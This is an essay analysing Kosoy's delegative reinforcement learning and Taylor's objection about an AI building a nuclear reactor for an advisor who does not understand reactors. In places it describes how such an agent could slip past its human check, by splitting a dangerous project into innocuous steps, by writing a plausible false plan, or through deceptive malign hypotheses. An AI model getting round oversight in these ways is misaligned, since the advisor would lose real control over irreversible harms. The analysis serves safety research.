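# When an AI's Physical Project Outruns the Human Advisor Supervising It

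## How a learning agent hands decisions to a human advisor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its later behaviour to collect more reward. Such agents usually learn by trial and error. That is acceptable in a board game or a simulator, where a mistake loses only one round, but not when the agent steers a spacecraft or assists in surgery. AI safety researchers have therefore designed agents that can stop and let a human choose. The human is called the advisor ("mentor" in some papers), and the agent's choice to let the advisor act in its place for one step is called a delegation.

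Between 2017 and 2019, Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the mathematics of one way for a learning agent to hand decisions to a human advisor, which she called delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents it most fully. A DRL agent acts alone only when it is confident that the advisor might have taken the same action. If the advisor meets certain conditions, the agent very probably avoids irreversible mistakes and in the long run performs almost as well as possible, even when the advisor alone would do much worse. The conditions are demanding, and a well-known objection to them involves an AI that builds a nuclear reactor for an advisor who does not know how reactors work.

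### Environments, discounting and regret

Kosoy models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. At each step, the environment is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks one of a finite number of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

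Later rewards count for less. A number γ between 0 and 1, the discount factor, fixes how much less: a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its face value. The agent's utility is

U = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. Roughly speaking, the agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred steps, and a γ of 0.999999 gives about a million.

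Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for an environment minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. The best policy is the one an agent would follow if it already knew the environment. A learning agent has to find out what its environment is like, so it will nearly always have some regret. Learning theorists care mainly about whether regret shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, because then the utility lost to learning becomes negligible over a long enough horizon.

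### Why no algorithm learns safely everywhere

Some environments make this impossible. Kosoy's example has two states and two actions. The agent starts in state s₁ and earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. State s₂ is a trap, meaning that the agent can never recover the long-term value it loses by entering. A second environment is the same except that a and b swap roles.

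An agent that does not know which of the two environments it is in has no evidence to guide its first action, and that action can put it in the trap. Suppose it starts with a with probability p. It then falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, and at least one of these numbers is one half or more. Falling in on the first step loses a fraction γ of the available utility, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least γ/2 in one of the two environments. This lower bound rises as the horizon gets longer.

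Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the same obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It cannot ignore an untried action, because that action might be the good one, but trying it risks permanent low reward.

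Most of learning theory leaves out traps. Some researchers assume that the environment contains none, while others divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. Others redefine regret to count only what the agent does from its present state onwards. Plaut and colleagues point out that, under this definition, an agent that has already entered Hell counts as a success, since every action there is equally good. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret in the episodic sense, over general enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

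Prior knowledge breaks the deadlock. For any task that a person can already do, the knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Engineers could write it down as a formal specification, but human knowledge of a task is often complicated and partly intuitive. Kosoy instead prefers a learning procedure that includes a human, and builds on a setting that the computer scientist Jeffery Clouse called "ask for help" in 1997. Newer agents still use this approach. For example, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns control to a mentor when it is uncertain.

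### The algorithm

The agent begins with a list of N hypotheses, all equally probable. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The theory assumes that one hypothesis on the list is true.

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
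2. At each step it takes the action which that policy recommends and tests it against every hypothesis that is still live. The action passes if every live hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking it in the current state.
3. If the action passes, the agent performs it. If it fails, the agent delegates. The advisor's action then affects the environment exactly as the agent's own would have, and the agent sees both the action and the new state.
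4. The agent updates the probabilities of all hypotheses by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the hypothesis it was following is among them, it performs any action that passes the test until the interval ends, and delegates when none does.

The agent runs the test in step 2 on its model of the advisor, without consulting the advisor, so it doesn't need to have seen a human take the action in that exact state. One delegation may rule out a hypothesis for every state, which can let the agent act alone in many states where it has never seen the advisor act.

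Step 5 lets the agent take a calculated risk by discarding far-fetched hypotheses. Without it, the agent would rarely get to act, because a single far-fetched hypothesis in which the advisor never takes some action would be enough to rule out that action for as long as the hypothesis had any probability. This carries a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis, and Kosoy bounds that chance by η(N − 1) over the agent's whole life.

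### The sane advisor

All of this depends on how the advisor acts. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state. First, every action the advisor takes with nonzero probability avoids traps, which formally means that the action preserves the highest value attainable from that state in the limit as γ approaches 1. Second, the advisor takes some long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

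The second condition is weak, since an advisor with ε = 0.01 may do something mediocre 98 times out of a hundred. The first condition allows no exceptions, and it is what makes the agent safe. If the true hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking an action, then a sane advisor might take it, so the action does not lead to a trap. An agent that takes only such actions itself, and delegates otherwise, stays out of traps as long as it has not discarded the true hypothesis.

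To illustrate the rule, suppose the agent has three actions. Action a is safe but mediocre. One of the other two is the best and the other leads to a trap, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which.

| | Advisor takes a | Advisor takes b | Advisor takes c | Trap action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | c |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | b |

Suppose the agent has drawn hypothesis 1, so its policy recommends b. Hypothesis 2 has not been ruled out, and under it the advisor would never take b, so b fails the test and the agent delegates. If the advisor takes a, the agent learns nothing, since both hypotheses gave a the same probability, and it delegates again. If hypothesis 1 is true, the advisor takes b with probability 0.4 each time, so the agent needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 delegations on average to see b. Seeing b rules out hypothesis 2, so b passes the test and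 the agent can take it alone from then on. The chance that ten delegations go by without a single b is about 0.6 percent. If hypothesis 2 is true, the advisor eventually takes c, and the agent gives up on b without ever taking it.

Suppose a earns 0.5 points per step, the best action earns 1, and hypothesis 1 is true. An agent that always plays safe by taking a loses 500 points over a thousand steps. An agent that always delegates loses about 300, because the advisor chooses a six times out of ten. The DRL agent sees the advisor choose a 1.5 times on average before the first b, so it loses about 0.75 points. Had it drawn hypothesis 2, it would have delegated over c in the same way and might have lost a little more before the interval ended. Kosoy makes the general point with the case in which every action is safe. An advisor who chooses at random then still counts as sane, and an agent that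 always delegates never does better than random choice.

The example also shows how brittle the first condition is. Suppose the advisor under hypothesis 1 takes the trap action c by mistake once in a million times. Action c then has a positive probability under both hypotheses, so it passes the test, which treats "almost never" the same as "often". Half the time, the agent draws hypothesis 2 at the start and takes c on its first step without asking the advisor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the advisor no longer meets the definition.

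### What the theorem guarantees

For an agent with N hypotheses and |A| actions, in each of which the advisor is ε-sane, and for γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that whichever hypothesis is true

Regret < C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), with Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4)

Here C is a fixed constant that she does not compute. The term t is the greatest rate at which the value of any state changes with γ, averaged over the hypotheses, and it measures how much harm a non-fatal mistake can do. As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the agent learns. Delegations also become rare, since their number grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a small probability that also shrinks as γ approaches 1. A horizon ten thousand times longer multiplies the bound on delegations by ten and divides the bound on regret by ten.

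Delegations run out because the agent learns from them. In the usual case, the recommended action has failed the test. The hypothesis behind the recommendation has a probability of at least η, or the agent would have discarded it, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes the action with a probability above ε. Under another remaining hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore helps the agent distinguish between the hypotheses, and the expected information gain is at least on the order of ηε. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). In the three-action example, this calculation is exact. The initial uncertainty is ln 2 and each delegation removes all of it with probability 0.4, so the expected number of delegations is ln 2/(0.4 × ln 2) = 2.5.

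Kosoy first proves a bound on the regret averaged over the hypotheses, and its four terms show where the losses come from:

Average regret ≤ C · [ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + |A|)/η²]

The first term accounts for the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The second is the loss from ending each interval in a state that is not quite the best one to continue from, and longer intervals reduce it. The third comes from following a wrong hypothesis until the rewards contradict it, and the fourth comes from delegating. Lowering η shrinks the first term and raising T shrinks the second, but both changes enlarge the third and fourth. To balance the terms, Kosoy lets η fall like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which produces the unusual exponent in the final result. The designer therefore has to choose the horizon in advance and set η and T to match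 it, so no single DRL agent has the guarantee for all horizons at once.

The guarantee is very loose, even for a tiny problem. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, Ξ is the fourth root of 10⁶ × 2.303 × 20 × 2, or about 98. Regret can never exceed 1, so if the unknown constant C is 1, the bound is uninformative unless 1 − γ is below about 10⁻⁸. It drops below 0.1 only when 1 − γ is near 10⁻¹², which is a horizon of about 32,000 years for an agent that acts once a second. At the same γ, the bound on delegations allows a probability of up to about 0.2 that the agent delegates more than 5.6 million times, which would occupy the advisor for 65 days at one delegation per second.

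Most of the factor of 98 comes from N. Going from the average over hypotheses to the worst case multiplies the bound by 10 here, and the averaged bound already falls below 0.1 when 1 − γ is near 10⁻⁸. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a DRL agent would perform badly, and the agent in the three-action example needed two or three delegations. The theorem is evidence that safe learning with an advisor is possible in principle, but it is a poor guide to how long that learning would take.

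Comparing their result with Kosoy's, Plaut and colleagues write that her bound grows linearly with the number of states. But the formula above depends on the number of hypotheses and actions, and states affect it at most indirectly, through t. Their other comparisons are sound, and one shows what is unusual about DRL. They measure their agent against its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even if its advisor falls far short of that.

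### What Kosoy had relaxed since 2017

The 2019 assumptions about the advisor came from weakening earlier ones several times. In the first version, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only the advisor saw the reward, and the agent had to infer from the advisor's choices what was valuable and what was dangerous. The environment could be almost anything, including one that is not an MDP, but the advisor had to be what Kosoy calls a soft maximiser, someone who is always more likely to take better actions and exponentially unlikely to take bad ones. The sharpness of this preference had to increase faster than the two-thirds power of the horizon.

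A reader asked in the comments how such an advisor could be safe, since a soft maximiser takes every action, even a fatal one, with some positive probability. Kosoy replied that the advisor and the agent both depend on the horizon, and that as the horizon grows, the probability of the fatal action falls fast enough for the expected loss to approach zero. In her example there are three actions, of which one leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The advisor alone is guaranteed only about half the possible value, because it may take the action earning 0 nearly as often as the one earning 1. The agent watches for a while, works out which action the advisor favours, and ends up with nearly all the possible value.

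That essay also explains why the advisor must in some sense know the true environment. If the same action leads to a trap in one possible world but is necessary for success in another, and no observation can distinguish the two beforehand, no procedure can guarantee a good outcome. Kosoy responded by weakening the guarantee. When the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does as well as possible judged by those beliefs. This is a reasonable requirement, but it means the advisor's understanding of the world limits what the agent can guarantee.

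*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) replaced the soft maximiser with a sane advisor, who needs only to avoid catastrophic actions and to have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. In return, the agent now had to observe the reward directly, and the environment had to be a finite MDP.

The restriction to MDPs matters, as an example with two long-memory worlds shows. In both worlds, the agent takes actions a and b for as long as it likes and then commits. After that, its rewards are proportional to how often it chose a in the first world, or b in the second. A single wrong choice barely reduces those rewards, so an advisor who tosses a coin between a and b until it is time to commit is sane in spirit in both worlds. But the worlds and the advisor's behaviour in them are indistinguishable until the agent commits, so it can't learn which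 action is better while it can still choose between them.

The October version also covered corrupt states, in which the reward signal or the advice is no longer reliable, for instance because somebody has tampered with the channel or manipulated the advisor. The agent's guarantee still holds if the advisor never takes an action that leads from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. Kosoy conceded that this condition was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It requires an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, so an AI meant to prevent catastrophes would have nothing to add.

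A month later, Kosoy took up that problem in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), which divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may strike at any step, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. Kosoy now allows the advisor to lose long-term value slowly in dangerous states. Her example is a search for a secret string of n binary digits. The advisor adds and erases digits at random, so finding the string takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, and each step carries a small risk of disaster. Left alone, the advisor is almost certain to fail. But if the full correct string is in front of them, the advisor acts on it with probability ε, and they hardly ever act on a wrong one. The agent has a short list of candidates. It can write one out in n steps and let the advisor decide whether to act on it, and its probability of catastrophe goes to zero as n grows. Kosoy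 notes that one can read the string as a plan of action that the advisor approves or does not. The arrangement works because the advisor can recognise a good plan that they would almost certainly not have found alone.

The 2019 paper leaves out the results on corruption and catastrophe mitigation, as MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), notes. The announcement also acknowledges that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". The paper's advance was to spell out how the bound depends on the number of hypotheses, on ε and on how damaging ordinary mistakes are. It assumes the strict advisor, who never takes a trap action in any state, including states that exist only because of the agent's earlier actions, such as a half-built reactor. Even the November version requires the advisor to avoid trap actions in safe states.

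## The reactor that the advisor does not understand

In 2018, Kosoy published an essay on her research agenda, which included DRL. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor questioned it in the comments, and within a few messages they were discussing the nuclear reactor.

### The exchange

Taylor first asked why anyone should assume an advisor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take an optimal one. Such an advisor would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its models of the world, because those models bear on which actions are catastrophic. She asked whether Kosoy was proposing a highly transparent AI, a bootstrapping process that builds up to capable systems in stages, or something else.

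Kosoy restated the question in terms of the AI's internal state. An agent's next action depends on its latest observation and on what it holds in memory, such as a half-finished plan. Theorists often leave out the memory and treat the action as depending only on the history of observations and actions. In principle this loses nothing, because the history determines the probability of each internal state, but sampling an internal state from the history alone is computationally intractable. So even if the AI behaved exactly as the advisor would, its reasoning would be hidden inside the machine, and an advisor who took over could not continue the same policy. Someone who acts sanely when working alone may not do so when taking turns with an AI. Kosoy called this a real problem and suggested solving it with a written "diary" of the reasoning.

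Taylor replied that this captured only part of her concern. She was also concerned that the advisor stops acting sanely when the AI has changed the environment. Her example was an AI carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't understand how reactors work.

Kosoy's version of the problem is like the one an engineer faces when taking over a colleague's half-finished bridge. The engineer knows how bridges work and mainly needs the colleague's notes. Taylor's advisor doesn't understand the engineering, so notes written for a specialist would not be enough. The advisor's ordinary habits, such as switching off a machine that makes an alarming noise, were safe before the AI started building but may not be safe next to a reactor.

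### Where the guarantee fails

Taylor objects to the proof's requirement that the advisor be sane in every state, not to its logic. For Kosoy, these states include ones that only the AI would bring about. If the AI can build a reactor, the advisor must have zero probability of making a fatal mistake even when the reactor is running with one pump broken. An advisor who would never have built a reactor has had no reason to learn how to handle that situation.

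The definition of a trap adds to the difficulty. An action is a trap action only if it lowers the value that the best possible policy could still obtain. A running reactor that needs a trained crew is therefore not a trap, since some policy would keep it safe. The AI can build and start the reactor without taking a trap action, even if the advisor who has to take over alone would almost certainly melt the core. Kosoy doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows from her definitions.

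An example shows what happens to the agent's beliefs when the advisor makes a mistake. Suppose the reactor is running, and somebody has to decide whether to leave the coolant pumps on or turn them off to inspect a pipe. The agent is considering two hypotheses.

| | Probability | Advisor leaves pumps on | Advisor turns pumps off | Effect of turning pumps off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
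| Hypothesis B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | The core later melts |

The zero under hypothesis B comes from the theorem's requirement that every hypothesis contain a sane advisor, not from watching the advisor. If B is true, turning the pumps off is a trap action, which a sane advisor never takes.

Suppose B is right about the reactor, but the real advisor knows nothing about reactors. The agent draws hypothesis A, whose policy recommends turning the pumps off. Hypothesis B gives that action zero probability, so the agent correctly delegates. The advisor turns the pumps off to see the pipe. The agent then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the advisor's choice, which makes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for A and 0.9 × 0 = 0 for B. After rescaling, A has a probability of 1. The agent had been 90 percent sure of the truth, but one ignorant act by the advisor eliminated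 it permanently, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Turning the pumps off now passes the agent's safety test at this reactor and at any other that A covers.

When the core melts, the agent has to reject A as well and has no hypotheses left. The update then divides by zero, and Kosoy notes that the algorithm can behave arbitrarily in this case.

The designer might try to fix this by allowing hypotheses in which the advisor makes mistakes. If B gave a probability of 0.01 to the advisor turning the pumps off, B would still have a probability of about 23 percent after the advisor's mistake. But the safety test, as before, does not distinguish a rare mistake from a habit. Turning the pumps off would now pass the test from the start, and an agent that had drawn A would do it without delegating.

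Kosoy's 2017 guarantee doesn't help either, because it measures the agent's performance by the advisor's beliefs. In her agenda, she calls it unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the traps in the real physical environment, and more realistic to assume that they know the traps in their own picture of it. But if the advisor believes that the pumps are optional, an agent that turns them off can still fully meet the guarantee.

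An ignorant advisor can break the sanity condition in several ways. Neither Kosoy nor Taylor separated them, but they call for different precautions.

### Handover in mid-project

In Taylor's example, the AI builds competently until it reaches a step it is unsure about, then hands over to the advisor, who makes a fatal mistake.

Since the advisor is sane under every hypothesis, the agent will often delegate just when its hypotheses disagree about whether an action leads to a trap. The advisor therefore handles no routine steps, only those that a system with a much better understanding of reactors could not settle. Even a low error rate adds up. An advisor who takes a trap action in one percent of handovers has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one over a hundred handovers.

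Kosoy acknowledged in her agenda that DRL also needs an advisor who is ready to act in the agent's place at any moment, which is unrealistic if the agent acts quickly. The advisor could instead take over for a whole interval of time, which counts as one action, but she pointed out that this makes the regret bound exponentially worse. The bound depends on the number of available actions, and with ten possible actions at each step, an interval of 20 steps allows 10²⁰ different sequences.

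### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A project can also go wrong without any handover. The AI can divide it into steps that the advisor sometimes takes, such as ordering pipes, pouring concrete or opening a valve.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Kosoy's papers. Suppose a project takes 20 steps, and at each one the advisor would take the AI's next action with a probability of 5 percent. The probability that the advisor would produce the whole sequence is

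0.05²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷

or about 10⁻²⁶. If the advisor had tried one sequence per second since the beginning of the universe, they would have had about one chance in 240 million of hitting on this one. Yet if every live hypothesis gives each step a positive probability, each step passes the test. The agent can perform all 20 in a row, with certainty and without a single delegation.

An improbable sequence can be harmless. Someone who chooses between two identical screws 20 times produces a sequence with a probability of one in a million, so a rule against improbable sequences would block a lot of harmless work. For the whole project to have even a 1 percent chance of coming from the advisor, the advisor would have to take each step 79 percent of the time. The calculation does show that knowing which single steps a person might take reveals very little about whether they would ever carry out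 the whole project.

With a sane advisor, the sequence could not end in disaster. If no step is a trap action in the state where the agent takes it, each step preserves all the attainable long-term value, and so do all 20 together. So if harmless-looking steps add up to a catastrophe, at least one must have been a trap action in the state that the earlier steps created. For example, opening a valve might be fatal only because the core behind it is now hot. The advisor still gives that step a 5 percent chance because they judge it by what opening a valve does elsewhere. This again violates the requirement that the advisor be sane in every state, but here the agent never asks the advisor anything.

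A reader commenting on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, made a related point about quantilization. In this technique, an AI samples actions that a human might take and chooses at random among the better ones. The commenter considers this safe when the result resembles a slightly lucky human, but warns that repeating it at every step could produce an unaligned system that picks human-like actions because they serve its own purposes.

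### Learning from an uninformed choice

Sometimes the advisor does something dangerous and is not harmed. In Byrnes's example, the AI delegates to the human, who plays a round of Russian roulette and survives. We would not want the AI to conclude that it may now enter the human in more rounds.

In Kosoy's terms, each round is a trap action because it loses long-term value on average, even if this one ended well. With six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. The human took the risk once, perhaps without understanding it, but the AI can repeat it as often as its policy specifies. The equivalent at a reactor might be an advisor who switches off an alarm system to finish a test on a day when nothing else goes wrong.

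DRL is efficient because the agent generalises from a single delegation, but this also spreads the advisor's mistakes. One uninformed choice by the advisor changes the agent's beliefs about every state that the surviving hypotheses cover.

Byrnes describes a later design by Kosoy that no longer assumes the human always avoids traps. At every step, the human reports how likely they are to succeed or fail over the next hour, day or month if they carry on without the AI. Suppose they correctly put their risk of failure in the next hour at 1 percent. The AI can then draw five samples of what they might do in that hour and choose the most promising. Even if it always mistakes a fatal option for the best one, the risk rises to no more than about 5 percent. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs that risk.

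The design requires the advisor to know how likely they are to make a fatal mistake, rather than never to make one. That is a weaker requirement, but Taylor's advisor might still not meet it. Suppose they are alone with a running reactor and report a 1 percent risk of failure when the true risk is 50 percent. Five samples could then raise the risk to 97 percent, while the AI would still calculate it as 5 percent or less.

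### Can the advisor simply stop?

An advisor who doesn't understand a project could refuse to continue it, but this defence works only if every state the AI can create has a safe stop. In that case, even a completely ignorant advisor could meet the first half of the sanity condition by always stopping. They would not meet the second half, which requires some chance of taking an optimal action, so the AI would learn little from them, but nobody would be hurt.

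For most of a reactor's construction, builders can safely walk away, because they leave behind only concrete and empty pipes. Once the reactor has run at power, walking away is no longer safe. A reactor produces energy by splitting large atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive. Inserting the control rods stops the splitting, but as the engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains, the fragments keep producing heat, called decay heat, no matter what.

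Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown. A reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70, enough to boil away about 27 litres of cold water every second. The output falls to about 20 megawatts within the first hour and 10 within the first day, which is still enough to boil away about 14 tonnes of water an hour. After that it declines much more slowly and remains significant for weeks or months.

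Other figures for decay heat are somewhat lower. Touran gives 6 to 7 percent at shutdown and less than 1 percent within a day, while Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Operation Summary* gives 5 to 6 percent at shutdown and less than 1 percent after about an hour. The amount depends on how the reactor ran before shutdown. Three or four days at full power leave much more decay heat than the same time at low power. An advisor who has just taken over therefore can't tell from the position of the control rods alone how much cooling the core needs.

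Without enough cooling, the core heats up until the fuel melts, as Nuclear Power Training's *Calculation Of Decay Heat* explains. Used fuel needs cooling even after it leaves the reactor. *Ultimate Heat Sink*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plan for reviewing reactors, therefore covers the size and type of the water source, such as a lake, a river or the ocean, that must absorb the heat after a normal shutdown or an accident. An advisor who shuts the reactor down, turns off the remaining machinery and goes home has taken a trap action, because the fuel still needs cooling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the chain reaction had already stopped when operators lost control of the cooling.

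Pressing the stop button at Chernobyl in 1986 may have made things worse. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the operators pressed it at 01:23:40, during a test, and three seconds later the power was surging. The cause of the surge remains disputed. One explanation is that water boiled at the bottom of the core and the reactor lost xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The other is that the control rods set off the surge as they entered the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and had his own conduct to defend, took the second view in *Nuclear Engineering International*. He wrote that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that its emergency shutdown system could drive it out of control when too few rods were in the core. If the rods did set off the surge, trained operators triggered the disaster with the one control that was supposed to be safe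 in every state; otherwise, they pressed the button too late for it to help.

A designer could require the AI to build only things that can be stopped safely at every stage. Some reactor designs aim for this by removing decay heat without pumps or operators. The requirement is sensible, but someone has to check that the finished design meets it, and an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't.

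### Would the AI ever start?

Kosoy answered Taylor differently, arguing that the advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI would not build one either. She gave a similar answer in a later discussion, when another researcher imagined an advisor who fails to realise that a complicated gadget built by the AI is a self-replicating nanorobot. She argued that the advisor will not do something complicated that they don't understand, so the AI can't do it either.

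This works well when a project is a single decision. If "build a reactor" were one action, one live hypothesis in which the advisor never takes it would be enough to block the AI. But in the 20-step project, the AI takes only smaller actions, such as ordering pipes and opening valves, which the advisor sometimes takes too.

Kosoy's answer also requires the AI to predict what the advisor would refuse to do in situations the advisor has never been in. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in designs that keep an AI close to a learned model of a trusted human. These designs limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the AI's behaviour and the model's. Roughly, this measures how much evidence an observer would expect to collect that the AI, rather than the model, was choosing the actions. The divergence adds up over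 time, so a long chain of unusual steps does increase it. Measured against the advisor's true behaviour, the 20-step sequence would have a divergence of about 86 bits.

The problem comes from the model of the human. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised learner that averages over all computable hypotheses about the human's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any of these hypotheses and an event that has never happened, a second hypothesis can agree with the first until the event occurs, and then predict that the human will do whatever earns the AI a nearly maximal reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. The second hypothesis needs a longer program because it has to describe the event and the reward, and each additional bit halves its initial weight. But if the event and the reward are simple to describe, that weight is not negligible. After the event,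 the AI can then pursue its reward almost without restraint and still stay within a moderate limit on divergence, even if the real human would never behave that way.

The first start-up of a reactor is simple to describe, but it appears nowhere in the record of an advisor who has never been near one. More data about the advisor hardly helps, because there are always simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

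They also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The model kept assigning some probability to simple behaviour, and an agent trained to stay close to the model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the theoretical failure exactly.

DRL is stricter than the designs in this paper. It allows an action only if every live hypothesis does, whereas designs that average over hypotheses can allow an action that many of them rule out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to DRL, but it is relevant to the softer version Kosoy said she had in mind, which would limit how far the AI's policy departs from the advisor's without dividing actions into allowed and forbidden ones. To apply such a limit, the AI would have to learn what the advisor's policy is.

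Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy close to DRL's approach. They would replace the averaging model with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, a principle they sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They could not test it, because the ideal version is too demanding to compute. In theory, it would make an AI pause before starting up its first reactor and ask the human what to do. If that human is Taylor's advisor, the AI would be asking someone who does not know how the reactor works.

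## Writing the plan down before acting

Kosoy's remedy for an advisor who cannot follow the AI's project is the diary she had mentioned to Taylor. The advisor writes down their reasoning as fully as they can before acting on anything complicated. An AI that takes only actions the advisor might take must then do the same, so it has to explain a reactor before building one.

The diary is a form of plan-level transparency, which means that an AI writes down its whole plan and its reasons before acting, so that the human can judge the project and not only the next step.

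### How the diary works

Kosoy treats the diary as part of the environment, so the advisor can see a plan written there but not a half-finished plan in the AI's memory. Two otherwise identical building sites therefore count as different states if one has a blank diary and the other has a diary explaining the reactor, and the advisor can act differently in each.

Suppose the advisor never loads fuel into a reactor while the diary is blank, but does so one time in five after reading a convincing explanation in it. While the diary is blank, loading the fuel fails DRL's safety test, so the AI has to delegate. Once the AI has written the explanation and learned how the advisor responds to it, the same action passes. An AI rewarded for a working reactor therefore has a reason to write the explanation.

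Writing the plan down first also helps when the AI divides a project into harmless-looking steps. The AI can still order pipes and pour concrete without writing anything, because people do both without explaining themselves. But if there is one step the advisor would never take unexplained, such as loading the fuel, the AI can't complete the project until it has written the explanation. The test still ignores how often the advisor would skip the explanation, though. If they would load the fuel unexplained even once in a thousand times, perhaps because they were in a hurry, the AI can skip the diary every time.

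Kosoy would also build a "cheap talk" assumption into the agent's prior. In game theory, cheap talk means messages that carry no penalty for the sender and change nothing by themselves. Under this assumption, writing a diary entry has no side effects on the world, so even a foolish entry can't be a trap action. The writing itself is harmless, but the diary is useful only because it changes what the advisor does next. The theorem requires an advisor who is sane in every state, and each possible text in the diary creates a new state. So an advisor who had to avoid every fatal mistake beside a running reactor must also avoid them after reading anything the AI might write.

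The diary also makes learning harder, because each hypothesis about the advisor must now specify how the advisor responds to different texts. If that raises the number of hypotheses from ten to a thousand and nothing else changes, Kosoy's bound on regret becomes about 1,300 times larger. She had no formal analysis of the diary when she proposed it, and said it would be great to have one.

### Is it only transparency?

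Taylor replied that having the AI write its reactor plan in the diary is essentially transparency. Kosoy agreed, but thought it mattered how the transparency arises. In DRL it follows from the learning method and the relatively mild assumption that there is a diary, whereas designers would otherwise have to add it by hand, using completely different techniques.

She has a point, because the AI learns what a good explanation is from the advisor's own practice, so nobody has to define it in advance. But an advisor who keeps patchy notes will get patchy notes from the AI, and Taylor's advisor has never written about reactors. If the advisor could not write a correct explanation, the strict test seems to forbid the AI from writing one either.

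The AI can get around this by writing one word at a time. A person who knows no reactor physics might still write almost any common word after almost any other, so both a correct explanation and a fluent false one can pass the test word by word. Kosoy's 2017 secret-string example worked because she assumed an advisor who hardly ever acts on a wrong string. The diary requires the same assumption about explanations of reactors, which the learning method doesn't provide.

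### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Kosoy's work, and the two discussed it in the comments. Shah doubted that traps deserved so much attention. He thought it very unlikely that an advanced AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that worked against people on purpose.

Kosoy answered that most intentional catastrophes also count as ignorance from a suitable point of view. One of her examples is a hypothesis that is itself a scheming agent. It predicts the world correctly for a long time, then makes a false prediction designed to lure the AI into a fatal action. The AI's hypotheses then conflict on something critical, so a DRL agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor chooses well, that choice is evidence against the malign hypothesis. But if the false prediction concerns a reactor's coolant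 pumps, the ignorant advisor may do what the malign hypothesis predicted.

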